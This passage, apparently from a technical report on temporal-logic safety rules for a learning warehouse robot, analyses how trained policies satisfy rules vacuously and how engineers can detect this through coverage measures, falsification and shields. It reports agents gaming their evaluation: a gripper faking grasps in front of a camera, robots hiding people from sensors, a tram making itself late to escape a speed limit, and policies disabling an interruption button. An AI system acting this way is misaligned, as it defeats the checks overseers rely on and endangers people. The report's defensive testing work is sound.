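A designer might respond by leaving the STL score out of the reward and paying only for distance covered. If the robot also has a speed limiter that reads m, there is still a path:

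route → measured distance m → speed limit → distance covered → reward

If a low reading slows the robot and slowing reduces its reward, the policy can get more reward by keeping the reading high. The tighter corner increased reward this way.

One way to remove an incentive is to base the reward on something the unwanted influence can't affect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system may have an incentive to change a user's opinions, because they affect what she clicks on. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from her original opinions, changing her opinions no longer affects the reward. For the warehouse robot, a designer could calculate the safety score in simulation from d, which would remove the direct path from m to the reward.

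The policy would still use m to find its way, so it could still benefit from changing what the sensor covers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes direct incentives to control a variable from incentives to control it for information. In its fitness tracker example, the incentive to influence physical activity is direct, while the incentive to influence the step count is for information. A robot that loses reward when it hits someone has an information incentive to point its camera towards people, while one that loses reward whenever m is low has a reason to point it away. Many robots would have both incentives.

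The diagrams show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is compared with others. Everitt and colleagues also note that the designer must already know the causal relationships. A designer can easily leave out the arrow from route to line of sight, and without it the diagram shows only the harmless way of raising m.

A diagram with no path through m doesn't rule out masking either. A planner that considers only route length has no incentive to control m, because m affects neither its decision nor its reward. If the shortest route happens to pass close to the shelf ends, the robot still hides people from its sensors. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition.

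### A gripper in front of a camera

A simulated robot once controlled a measurement in this way, although the measurement was a human judgement, not an STL trigger. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. A neural network learned to predict which clip a person would prefer, and its predictions served as the policy's reward.

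OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The robot did not need to intend to "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, because the judges preferred camera clips that looked like grasping, and training reinforced whatever produced those clips. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

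Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback during training. When they collected all the feedback at the start, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. An STL rule is more like feedback collected at the start, because the formula stays the same as the policy changes.

The gripper example shows that training can find behaviour that only looks successful to the camera. It differs from masking because the gripper faked a grasp rather than hiding a person, and it put nobody at risk. Neither the gripper nor the Tempe crash is an example of a policy that learned to keep an STL trigger false. The reason to expect such a policy is the reward calculation, which shows that routes that hide a person from the sensors can earn more reward, but not how often training will find them.

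### Comparing the measured trigger with the true one

In a simulator, or in a warehouse with overhead cameras, an engineer can check for masking directly. The engineer first evaluates "always not near" twice, once with m and once with d.

| always ( m > 2 ) | always ( d > 2 ) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | Nobody came near, and the trigger never fired. |
| holds | fails | Somebody came near, and the trigger never fired. |
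| fails | holds | The trigger fired only on false alarms. |
| fails | fails | Somebody came near, and the trigger fired, though perhaps not at the same time. |

The second row distinguishes the hidden picker from the empty aisle. If the rule applies only in one operating mode, the engineer should leave the mode out of the version with d. Otherwise neither version will detect the robot speeding past a picker in another mode.

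The last row is the difficult one. Dokhanchi and colleagues check each trace for antecedent failure, but a single detection in a trace is enough to avoid a warning. Suppose the robot comes within 2 metres of 200 pickers in one long trace. It detects one and brakes for her, then speeds past the other 199 while m is 8. The rule holds and the check gives no warning. Adding the same check on d only confirms that somebody came near.

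To find partial masking, the engineer has to calculate how much of the time near people the trigger covered:

**coverage = time with d ≤ 2 and m ≤ 2 ÷ time with d ≤ 2**

For the person 1.9 metres from the path, coverage is 100% if the engineer takes m directly from the scanner and 0% after the persistence filter. Calculating coverage after each step shows where the signal was lost.

Coverage by time can overstate how well the robot detects people, however. Suppose that, in the run where the robot brakes to 0.25 m/s for one picker and passes a hidden one at 1.5 m/s, both stand 1 metre from its path. The robot spends about 13.9 seconds near the first picker and 2.3 seconds near the second, so coverage is 86%, although it never detected the second. The robot spends longer near people it slows down for, so detected people count for more. If the engineer instead divides the trace into encounters,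 each lasting from when d falls to 2 until it rises above 2 again, the result is one detection in two encounters.

Counting encounters can also give the more dangerous robot the higher coverage. Suppose one robot takes a detour around each of the 95 pickers it detects and passes close to 5 hidden ones. Its coverage is zero, because it comes near only the people it hasn't detected. Another robot drives close to all 100, brakes for 80 and speeds past 20. Its coverage is 80%, but it puts four times as many people in danger. The engineer therefore also needs the number of undetected encounters and the total time with d ≤ 2 and v > 0.3.

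To find out whether the policy is responsible, the engineer can replay the same floor, with the same people and sensors, using policies saved at different stages of training. If later policies produce more undetected encounters, the increase must come from how the robot moves, since nothing else differs between the replays.

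## What an audit of trained policies found

The reward arithmetic shows that training can favour runs in which the trigger never fires, but not how often this happens. Bacchiani trained hundreds of policies in small simulated worlds, measured whether a chosen part of each policy's rule had any effect, and published the results as a preprint in September 2026. His main claim is that a policy's pass rate and task reward aren't enough to tell why it passes.

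### Two safe paths across the ice

FrozenLake is a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. Bacchiani's version adds an activation square and a reset square. An agent that steps on the first must later visit the second:

**eventually goal, and always not hole, and always ( activated → eventually reset )**

One path of eight moves crosses the activation square and later the reset square. Another path of the same length never touches the activation square. Both reach the goal, earn the same task reward and satisfy the rule.

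The mutation test from model checking distinguishes the two paths. Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last part of the rule into "always not activated". The path that avoids the activation square still satisfies the altered rule, so it never had to meet the reset requirement. The other path breaks the altered rule because it satisfied the original only by visiting the reset square.

### Measuring vacuity across runs

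When chance affects what happens, one policy can produce many different runs. Bacchiani therefore defines conditional vacuity as the share of a policy's successful runs in which the chosen part of the rule did no work. Suppose the ice is slippery and a policy crosses it ten times:

| What happened | Runs | Rule | Reset duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without touching the activation square | 6 | holds | did no work |
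| Touched the activation square, then reset, then reached the goal | 2 | holds | did work |
| Touched the activation square and reached the goal without resetting | 1 | fails | not counted |
| Fell into a hole | 1 | fails | not counted |

Eight runs passed, and the rule's trigger never fired in six of them, so the conditional vacuity is 6/8, or 0.75. The measure covers only passing runs, so it excludes the two failures and is undefined for a policy that always fails.

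High conditional vacuity may be unavoidable. In an empty warehouse, for example, no policy can trigger a rule about people. Bacchiani accounts for this with the environmental floor, the lowest conditional vacuity any policy could achieve while satisfying the rule at or above a chosen rate. Suppose a policy heads for the activation square whenever it can and succeeds in eight runs out of ten, but still slides past the square in a quarter of its successful runs. If no policy that succeeds at least as often has lower vacuity, the floor is 0.25. The first policy is then 0.5 above the floor, and that excess comes from its behavior.

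The floor doesn't account for task reward, so the policy that reaches it may be very slow. A second comparison, matched-reference excess, subtracts the average vacuity of other trained policies with similar performance from the policy's own vacuity. Performance counts as similar if satisfaction rates are within 0.02 and task rewards are within 5% of the possible range. If those policies average 0.6, the policy in the table has an excess of 0.15.

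### The training set-up

Bacchiani used Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Here a situation includes the agent's position, the time step and whatever the rule still requires, so the table distinguishes an agent that still has to reset from one that doesn't. The worlds are small enough to calculate the best possible policy exactly. Training stopped when the learner matched that policy or when the largest training budget ran out.

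He compared three reward schemes:

- The *task reward* is the world's ordinary reward, and the rule plays no part in it.
- The *pass-only reward* is a single payment at the end of a run that satisfies the rule.
- The *shaped reward* adds smaller rewards and penalties along the way, depending on whether the agent gets closer to satisfying the rule.

Shaping can change which policy is best. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Bacchiani avoids this by assigning a score to every situation and rewarding only changes in the score. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the last score minus the first. The total then depends only on whether the run passed, so the same policies are best under the shaped reward as under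 the pass-only reward.

For most worlds he trained 50 policies with each scheme, each from a different random seed.

### FrozenLake results

The floor in FrozenLake is 0, since the path through both special squares is as good as any other. Both kinds of path earn the maximum reward under all three reward schemes, so none of the schemes favors either kind, but the policies still did not split evenly between them.

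| Reward scheme | Average excess over matched policies | 95% interval | Policies in which the reset duty did no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-only | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

Bacchiani reports the averages and intervals, and that 44 of the 50 pass-only policies had a positive excess. The other two counts are this report's calculations from his averages. This version of FrozenLake has no randomness, so a fixed policy always follows the same path and its vacuity is either 0 or 1. The counts reproduce all three averages if all 149 satisfying policies form one comparison group.

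The counts are easier to interpret than the excesses. When every policy in a group is compared with all the others, the excesses must average zero across the group, so a high figure for one scheme lowers the others. The shaped reward's −0.165 therefore partly reflects how vacuous the pass-only policies were. In the counts, shaped and task-only training differ by about 9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 50 policies in each group. The pass-only reward differs clearly from both. Even with shaping, about half the policies never triggered the duty.

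Of the 50 task-only policies, 49 passed the rule, even though it had no effect on their reward. Of these, 21 appear to have triggered the duty and carried it out, presumably because the reset square happened to lie on their way to the goal. A policy's compliance with a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule shaped its training.

Bacchiani doesn't test why the pass-only reward favoured the untriggered path. One plausible reason is that the agent moves largely at random early in training. If it steps on the activation square, it must also find the reset square before it can get any reward, whereas otherwise it only has to reach the goal. The learner would then get its first rewards mostly on untriggered paths and keep to them. Shaping could change this without changing which policies are best. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that in a table-based learner, shaping has the same effect as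 starting from different estimates.

For the warehouse, removing the bias in the robustness score would not be enough, since the pass-only reward has no such bias and still produced the most vacuous policies of the three schemes. To check whether one setting was responsible, Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, other learning rates, and a second learning algorithm.

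### Worlds where the reward made no difference

In Taxi, the agent must pick up and drop off a passenger within 22 steps, and if it sets off a maintenance warning, it must return to a maintenance location. Bacchiani trained only five policies per scheme, and all 15 avoided the warning, so the maintenance duty never applied. He attributes this to the environment rather than the rewards, but his only evidence is that the policies all behaved alike. That doesn't rule out an equally successful policy that sets off the warning and deals with it. A calculated floor of 1 would show that no such policy exists.

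A simulated water tank gave the opposite result. Its controller must keep the water level within bounds, and after opening or closing the flow it must stay in the new mode for a set time. The tank's dynamics force the controller to switch, so the requirement to stay in the new mode applied in the successful runs of every policy trained on the pass-only or shaped reward. A rule like this is much easier to test than one about people, because the controller can't do its job without triggering it.

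Vacuity can also be harmless. In an office world, the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order, and the rule lists both orders as alternatives. Each alternative was vacuous in roughly half the policies, with no clear difference between reward schemes. An agent that always fetches the coffee first has made a choice that the rule allows. In a variant that forbids stepping on decorations, policies trained under every reward scheme went around them with no loss.

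### The grid with an enemy

The world closest to the warehouse is a grid of 15 by 9 squares with an opponent circling the centre. It comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), in which a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting a wall or the opponent. Bacchiani added a conditional:

**always ( enemy near → eventually enemy far )**

A policy could satisfy this requirement by retreating every time the enemy was near or by never going near the enemy. The experiment doesn't show which the policies did, because two of the three schemes never produced a policy that satisfied the whole rule. Bacchiani reports that the 11 shaped policies passed, but not whether the enemy was ever near. The table gives the number of policies that learned to satisfy the rule in this world and three others.

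| World | Task only | Pass-only | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Absent supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gold and whisky | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the two larger grids, training for up to a million episodes on the task reward, or two million on the pass-only reward, didn't help. The shaped and pass-only rewards have the same best policies, so the shaped reward succeeded because it made those policies easier to find. In the whisky world, where drinking makes later actions unreliable, more training allowed the task-only learner to catch up.

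The absent-supervisor world also has a conditional rule, which says that if the supervisor is away, the agent must still avoid actions that would earn a punishment. The agent can't control whether the supervisor is there, so it can't pass by avoiding the trigger. The policies trained on the task reward and the pass-only reward satisfied the rule in only half their runs.

In another world, the task reward conflicted with the rule. The rule forbade pressing a button that disabled the mechanism for interrupting the agent, but 47 of the 50 task-only policies pressed it. None of the policies trained on the other two rewards did.

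### Why removing a clause and retraining may show nothing

Comparing training runs with and without the reset duty can mislead an engineer about whether the duty influenced training. Bacchiani's theorem explains why. Without the duty, the rule requires only reaching the goal and avoiding holes. Both paths earn the full pass-only reward under either version of the rule, so the two runs could end on different paths by chance.

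A policy that satisfies a rule with certainty is optimal for both that rule and any weaker version of it, because it also satisfies the weaker version with certainty and no policy can do better. The same is true under Bacchiani's shaped reward, because that reward has the same best policies. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that policies tied in this way usually visit different states or take different actions.

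The experiment can still be useful, because the theorem covers which policies are best, not which of them training produces. The FrozenLake results suggest that this outcome can vary systematically with the reward. The pass-only and shaped rewards have the same best policies, but about twice as many trained policies left the duty untriggered under the pass-only reward. Removing a clause could have a similar effect, which a comparison over many seeds could detect but a single pair of training runs could not.

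Weakening a clause can also fail for simpler reasons. The altered rule may be trivial, it may duplicate the rule produced by altering another part, or the environment may make it equivalent to the original. Bacchiani examined 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, and only 631 passed his checks on the formula alone.

As a control, he trained 50 policies to visit the activation square and 50 to avoid it. Every policy met its objective, and the two groups moved in clearly different ways. This confirms that his method can detect an effect of the objective on training, but opposite objectives were almost guaranteed to produce a difference. The control isn't evidence that the reset duty influenced any training run.

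### How far the results reach

The evidence that a reward scheme changes vacuity comes from one small grid in one preprint by a single author, Bacchiani, who has published his code and data. He also defined the reset duty that the result depends on. For the worlds he took from earlier work, he kept the published maps, rewards and dynamics but often had to write the rule himself.

His rules use linear temporal logic over finite traces, in which a statement such as "enemy near" is either true or false at each step, with no distances, speeds or robustness scores. The experiments therefore don't test how strongly a robustness reward favours raising m, or what happens when triggering the rule reduces working time, as it does for the warehouse robot. Both the reward and the lost time would probably increase vacuity, but the size of the effect is unknown. Larger worlds would also require estimating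 the floor and the best policy, which he calculated exactly.

The audit also assumes that every label is correct, so it can't distinguish a missed enemy from a distant one. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) notes that most work on training deep networks with such specifications also ignores errors in the labels.

Learners can exploit those errors. In a grid world in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent digs for gold with an imperfect model of which squares contain it. One method usually learned to dig repeatedly in the same square, apparently because it treated each dig as new evidence of gold. That agent benefited from making something false look true, and a masking robot would benefit from the opposite error. An audit using the same faulty labels would miss either error, so the comparison with the true distance is still necessary.

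### Whether to prefer the policy that triggers the rule

When two policies have the same pass rate and task reward but one passes vacuously more often, Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause more, or to retrain towards that behaviour. This is sensible because a vacuous pass is no evidence of how the policy would respond to the trigger, and the policy may have had little practice in those situations during training.

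In FrozenLake this advice is safe to follow, because stepping on the activation square harms nobody. In the warehouse, though, triggering the rule means coming within 2 metres of a person. Suppose one policy uses aisles where nobody works, while another takes an equally quick route past the pickers and brakes for each of them. Following Bacchiani's advice would mean choosing the second, although its safety depends on sensors and brakes that the first rarely needs. Retraining to reduce vacuity could also bring back the incentive to approach people.

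The advice can even favour a dangerous policy over a safe one. A robot that brakes for one picker and speeds past another it hasn't detected has triggered the rule, so its conditional vacuity is 0. A robot that takes a detour around everyone never triggers the rule, so its conditional vacuity is 1.

Other researchers have wanted agents to avoid situations that trigger their rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers cases where an agent gets into a position in which it can't obey every applicable rule. It suggests that a designer might punish whatever the agent does next, by different amounts, so that it learns to avoid such positions.

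Avoiding a trigger can defeat the purpose of a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a tram that must obey the speed limit unless it is running late. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds. Written as a conditional, the rule is "if on time, obey the limit", and the tram makes the trigger false by becoming late. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and holds an agent responsible for suspending a rule if it took an action that made suspension more likely than another available action would have.

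Alcaraz tested this idea on six small hand-built cases. The policy that earned the most reward behaved as intended in only one, where something outside the agent's control had suspended the rule. He then made the agent prioritize avoiding violations, then avoiding the use of exceptions it had created, and then reward. This produced the intended behaviour in four cases, and two more elaborate versions did so in five and six. The cases illustrate his definition, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work elsewhere.

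Alcaraz's test would not suit the warehouse either. If a clear floor counts as an exception to the speed limit, a robot that takes the next aisle at full speed instead of creeping past the picker has created that exception itself. The test would probably class this as norm avoidance. The tram and the robot both make a trigger false by their own actions, but a late tram is undesirable, whereas keeping people well away from a fast robot is part of what the warehouse needs.

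Majumdar and colleagues' condition on controllers fits the warehouse better than a preference for triggering the rule, because it doesn't require the robot to approach anyone. Bacchiani also recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger to occur, which would show how the robot responds to a nearby person without rewarding it for seeking one out.

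## Tests that make the trigger occur

To see how the robot treats a nearby person, an engineer needs runs in which somebody is near it, and random testing produces few of them. Suppose the warehouse floor measures 100 by 100 metres and the robot drives 90 metres in a straight line in a minute. About 373 square metres of floor lie within 2 metres of its route. Ignoring the shelving, a simulated picker who stands at a random spot is near the robot in 3.7% of runs. If the robot's sensors miss people in a half-square-metre patch beside the route, random placement puts the picker there about once in 20,000 runs.

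### Searching for a violation

Falsification replaces random choice with a search for inputs that make a system break its rule. It works as a loop:

1. The tester describes each possible test by a few numbers, such as where a picker starts and when she begins to walk.
2. A program simulates the run and calculates the rule's robustness.
3. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next test, looking for a lower score.
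4. The loop ends when the robustness falls below zero, which means the system has broken the rule, or when the budget of simulations runs out.

The choice of numbers in step 1 limits what the search can find. Prabhu and Savaliya, in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*, give the example of an 80-second input signal. If the tester sets its value every 2 seconds, the optimiser has 41 numbers to choose. Fewer numbers make the search easier, but the input then changes more slowly, which may exclude an input that breaks the rule.

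### Why the search can stall

The warehouse rule's score helps the optimiser falsify the rule only when the sensor detects the picker. Moving a detected picker from 5 metres away to 4 lowers the score from 3 to 2, but m is 8 for any picker beyond the sensor's range. Every run in which the picker stays out of range therefore scores 6, and the optimiser can't use the score to find changes that would bring the picker closer to the robot.

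The hidden picker also scores 6, so an optimiser that minimises the measured score will move its tests away from blind spots, where the robot is most dangerous. Calculating the score from d, which is known exactly in simulation, fixes this. A picker one metre from a robot moving at 1.5 m/s then scores −1, whether or not the sensors detect her.

A search can also stall after the trigger has fired. In the car engine search where Ferrère and colleagues measured the pedal angle in revolutions, every attempt scored 0.028. The search began with a jump of 10.1 degrees, just over the threshold, so the trigger fired from the start. But the score came from moments when the pedal was still, 0.028 revolutions short of a triggering jump. Changing the size of the jump did not change the score at those moments.

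With output robustness, which ignores the trigger's margin, the same search found a violation after 88 attempts. This score is infinite whenever the trigger stays false, so it can't guide a search towards the trigger. Ferrère and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an input that already made the trigger fire. But on their fuel-cell model, which has close to 4,000 blocks, neither score led to a violation.

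### Firing the trigger first

Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications*, use separate searches for the trigger and the consequent. As Ferrère and colleagues describe the method, it first looks for a prefix, an opening stretch of input that makes the trigger true, and then for a suffix, a continuation that makes the consequent false.

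Take the rule that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A two-part search would go like this:

1. Vary the throttle and brake until the car shifts into first gear.
2. Keep that stretch of input fixed. Later pedal movements can't undo a shift that has already happened, so the trigger has fired in every test from here on.
3. Vary only what follows, looking for an input that makes the car leave first gear too soon.

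The search for the warehouse rule has to be divided earlier, because once the distance reaches 2 metres it is too late to affect whether the robot arrives slowly. The tester could end the prefix when the picker is about 7 metres away, since the robot has to start reacting at 6.2 metres if she walks straight towards it. The second search would vary what she does next, such as stopping, turning back or speeding up.

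Akazaki (2016), in *Falsification of Conditional Safety Properties for Cyber-Physical Systems with Gaussian Process Regression*, uses Gaussian process regression to estimate which inputs are likely to make the trigger true, so that the search for a violation can concentrate on them. The regression fits a curve to the results of earlier tests and gives each prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from those tests.

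The choice of which starting position to test next should depend on the uncertainty of each prediction as well as the predicted distance. Suppose the curve predicts that one starting position for the picker will bring the lowest distance in the run to 2.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and that another will bring it to 3.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of the distance falling to 2 metres or less is about 12% for the first position and 23% for the second. The second is the better one to try, although its predicted distance is greater.

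A smooth curve fits m badly at the edge of a blind spot, where the reading jumps from 1 metre to 8 as the picker moves a few centimetres. Fitting the curve to d avoids that jump, but d can jump too, for example where a small change in her position makes the robot take another aisle. The tester may then need separate curves for different parts of the floor.

When the trigger consists only of inputs, the tester doesn't need to search for it. Prabhu and Savaliya build the trigger into the program that generates the inputs. If a requirement concerns what happens after a pulse on the throttle, every test contains such a pulse, and the optimiser works only on the response. Their formulas don't allow outputs in the trigger, so their method doesn't cover the warehouse rule. But a simulator can achieve much the same effect by sending a picker out of a side aisle when the robot comes within a set distance.

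### A gear change in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems of this kind, includes the first-gear rule. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 2,000 transmission runs in 2016, and a similar rule's trigger fired in only 6 of them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Each tool had ten attempts, usually with up to 1,500 simulations each. In one set of results, the teams could choose the shape of the throttle and brake signals, while in the other, the signals had to stay constant between jumps, with at most one jump every 5 seconds.

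The table gives the number of attempts that found a violation, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Method | Teams choose the signal shape | Stepped signals required |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 of 10; 923 | 10 of 10; 20.5 |
| ARIsTEO: searches a faster approximation of the model | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 13.5 |
| ATheNA: follows a target written by engineers | 5 of 10; 390.2 | 10 of 10; 85.9 |
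| ForeSee: avoids comparing margins from different parts of the rule | 10 of 10; 34.0 | 10 of 10; 34.0 |
| Part-X: divides the inputs into regions and searches each | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 13.3 |

For this rule, ATheNA's team gave the robustness score no weight. After studying the model, they set the search to bring the throttle close to 35%, then 0%, then 50%, and to brake hard. This sequence looks like a way to make the car speed up, drop back into first gear and leave it again. The search found more violations than random choice when teams chose the signal shape, but it took about four times as many simulations as random choice when the signals had to be stepped.

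The shape of the signals seems to matter more than the optimiser. With stepped signals, random choice succeeded every time and needed fewer simulations than ForeSee. ForeSee used stepped signals in both sets of results, so the steps may largely explain its perfect record in the first. When the signal shape wasn't fixed, Part-X joined its points with smooth curves and found nothing. Khandait and colleagues don't explain the difference, but abrupt pedal changes could plausibly cause more gear changes. For the warehouse, this suggests that the tester should think carefully about how simulated pickers can move. If they only walk steadily along the middle of an aisle, even a good optimiser won't reveal that a robot fails when somebody steps out.

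A search can fail even when the trigger fires often. The competition also includes a version of the engine rule that is triggered when the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse. With stepped signals, roughly half of all random inputs should contain such a jump. Random choice found no violation in ten attempts, while ForeSee needed an average of 2.5 simulations to find one. Part-X estimated that at least 59% of the inputs break the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the random result. The entries may have used different settings, so these figures are weak evidence about which method is better.

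### Putting a person in the robot's way

A trained policy complicates all of these methods because it helps determine whether its own trigger fires. The tester therefore has to supply the person and control her movements. A sensible first step is to run the policy many times, map where it drives, and mark every spot within 2 metres of those routes that its sensors don't cover. The tester can then place simulated pickers in those blind spots, on the open parts of the usual routes, and just outside the 2-metre threshold.

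The tester then scores each run with the true distance:

**always[0,60] ( d ≤ 2 → v ≤ 0.3 )**

This formula is also conditional, so the robot can still satisfy it vacuously. A run with a picker therefore needs three possible results: a pass, a failure, or "no contact" if d never falls to 2. A small set of tests for the warehouse might look like this:

| Test | What the simulated picker does | What it checks | The robot passes if |
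|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | Stands in plain view, 1 m from the usual route | Braking for a visible person | The rule holds with d |
| Shelf end | Stands 1 m inside a side aisle, close to the nearer shelf | People hidden by shelving | The rule holds with d |
| Edge of the circle | Stands 1.9 m from a straight part of the route | Filters that ignore short detections | The rule holds with d at every normal driving speed |
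| Loaded side | Stands beside the route, on the side the load blocks | People hidden by the load | The rule holds with d |
| Step forward | Stands in the robot's path and walks towards it when d falls to 2.1 m | Late turns | The rule holds with d, and the robot has stopped before any contact |
| Sudden stop | Walks ahead of the robot, then stops | Following people too closely | The rule holds with d, and the robot has stopped before any contact |
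| Empty floor | No picker | Robots that are slow everywhere | It covers at least 80 m in the minute |

Each row is a starting point for a search. The optimiser can shift the picker by a few centimetres, change when she moves or drop some of the sensor readings to find a higher speed while d is at most 2. The tester should also record m, to tell whether a failure came from the robot's braking or its sensing.

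A robot that takes detours will often get a "no contact" result, which doesn't count as a failure but gives no evidence about its braking. The tester can try again with a picker who steps out later, when the robot has no side aisle left. At 1.6 m/s she is slightly faster than the robot, so on open floor she can eventually get close to it even if it keeps moving away. The robot passes if it has already stopped when she reaches it.

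### Who should have to meet a person

It might seem simpler to put the missing condition into the robot's own rule, by adding a second clause:

**eventually[0,60] ( m ≤ 2 )**

The robot could then no longer satisfy its specification with a run in which the trigger never fires. But it would also violate the specification whenever it was alone, including for a whole night shift in an empty building.

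The clause would be dangerous if used as a reward. Its robustness is the highest value of 2 − m during the minute, and when "and" joins it to the speed rule, the combined score is the lower of the two. A robot alone in an aisle scores −6. If it comes within 5 metres of a picker, it scores −3, and within 3 metres, −1. Each metre closer adds a point, so training would teach the robot to look for people and drive towards them.

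The clause wouldn't prevent masking either. If the robot slowly passes one detected picker, it satisfies the clause for the whole minute, even if it speeds past others its sensors miss. A robot whose detector mistakes a stack of pallets for a person could also satisfy the clause by passing the pallets slowly.

The same requirement makes sense for the tests, as long as it uses d. When a run fails "eventually d ≤ 2", the tester moves the simulated picker and leaves the robot's reward unchanged. The tester should require contact in every test with a picker, because a single triggered run keeps a whole suite from being weakly vacuous.

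This separation is easy to lose when the tests are reused. An engineer who trains the policy on them should leave the contact requirement out of the reward, and one who uses them to choose between policies shouldn't count "no contact" as a failure.

### The limits of these tests

A simulator can place a picker one metre in front of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s. The robot needs about 1.7 metres to stop, so it can't pass the test, and we learn nothing about the policy from the failure. Inserted people can also push a policy into positions it would never reach in normal work. To avoid this, every picker should walk to her position at a realistic speed from somewhere a person could have been. A picker could realistically step out from behind a shelf, so a failure there counts even if the robot had no time to brake once she appeared, because it should have slowed before the corner or taken it wider.

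The simulated sensors may also be wrong. If the simulator gives the robot exact distances, the picker will never be hidden from the robot in the shelf-end test. Adding obstructions, filters and delays helps, but real detectors may miss people in patterns that the simulator doesn't reproduce. A search can also find violations that occur only because of an error in the simulation. Repeating some of the tests on the real robot, with a dummy in place of the picker and an overhead camera to measure d, would catch some of the missed violations and some of the false ones.

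Even with perfect sensors, a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. *Stochastic Local Search* points out that such testing makes engineers more likely to find problems early, but can't guarantee that they find a bug. For example, on the first-gear rule, ARIsTEO and Part-X found no violation in ten attempts each when they chose the signal shape, while ForeSee found one every time.

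Part-X tries to estimate, with 95% confidence, what share of the inputs would break the rule. Its competition results show that such estimates can be badly wrong. For the second-gear version of the rule with stepped signals, the upper limit of its estimate was zero, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Choosing inputs at random took 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of the inputs break the rule. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these estimates in depth.

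Plain random sampling supports a weaker claim that is easier to check. If at least 1% of possible tests would fail, the chance of drawing 300 at random without a failure is less than 5%. This result applies only to the policy tested and the mix of tests sampled, which may differ from what happens in the warehouse. After retraining, the robot may use different routes with different blind spots, so the tester has to map the blind spots and place the pickers again.

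## Shields and rules that hold when detection fails

A shield checks every action before the robot carries it out, even in runs that the tests did not cover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the source of the grid with the circling opponent, explains how to build one for a learning agent.

### How a shield works

The engineer supplies the rule and a rough model of how the robot's surroundings can change. A program treats these as a game in which the environment chooses each new reading, the robot chooses each action, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the robot can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if that action keeps the robot inside the winning region.

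The shield therefore acts well before a violation. In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, the inflow can add 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The warehouse robot has to start reacting when a picker is 6.24 metres away (the 6.2 metres from earlier, before rounding). Suppose its shield checks ten times a second and the sensor puts her at 6.5 metres:

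1. The policy proposes to continue at 1.5 m/s.
2. The shield predicts the worst result. The robot and the picker can approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so she could be 6.19 metres away by the next check.
3. The shield tests this result against the rule. From 6.19 metres, the robot might not get down to 0.3 m/s before she is within 2 metres.
4. The shield replaces the proposed action with braking.

At 6.6 metres, the shield would have allowed the action. Other shields give the policy a list of allowed actions in advance instead of correcting its choice. In both designs, the shield blocks an action only if the model predicts that it could lead to a violation.

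The game needs a finite number of positions, so it is a poor fit for continuous movement. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a different check. Their shield adds an emergency stop to the end of the policy's next step. It calculates all the space the robot might occupy during this combined movement and all the space that obstacles might reach, allowing for measurement error and delay. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, had already used a shield to stop a robot arm completely before a person comes within its range.

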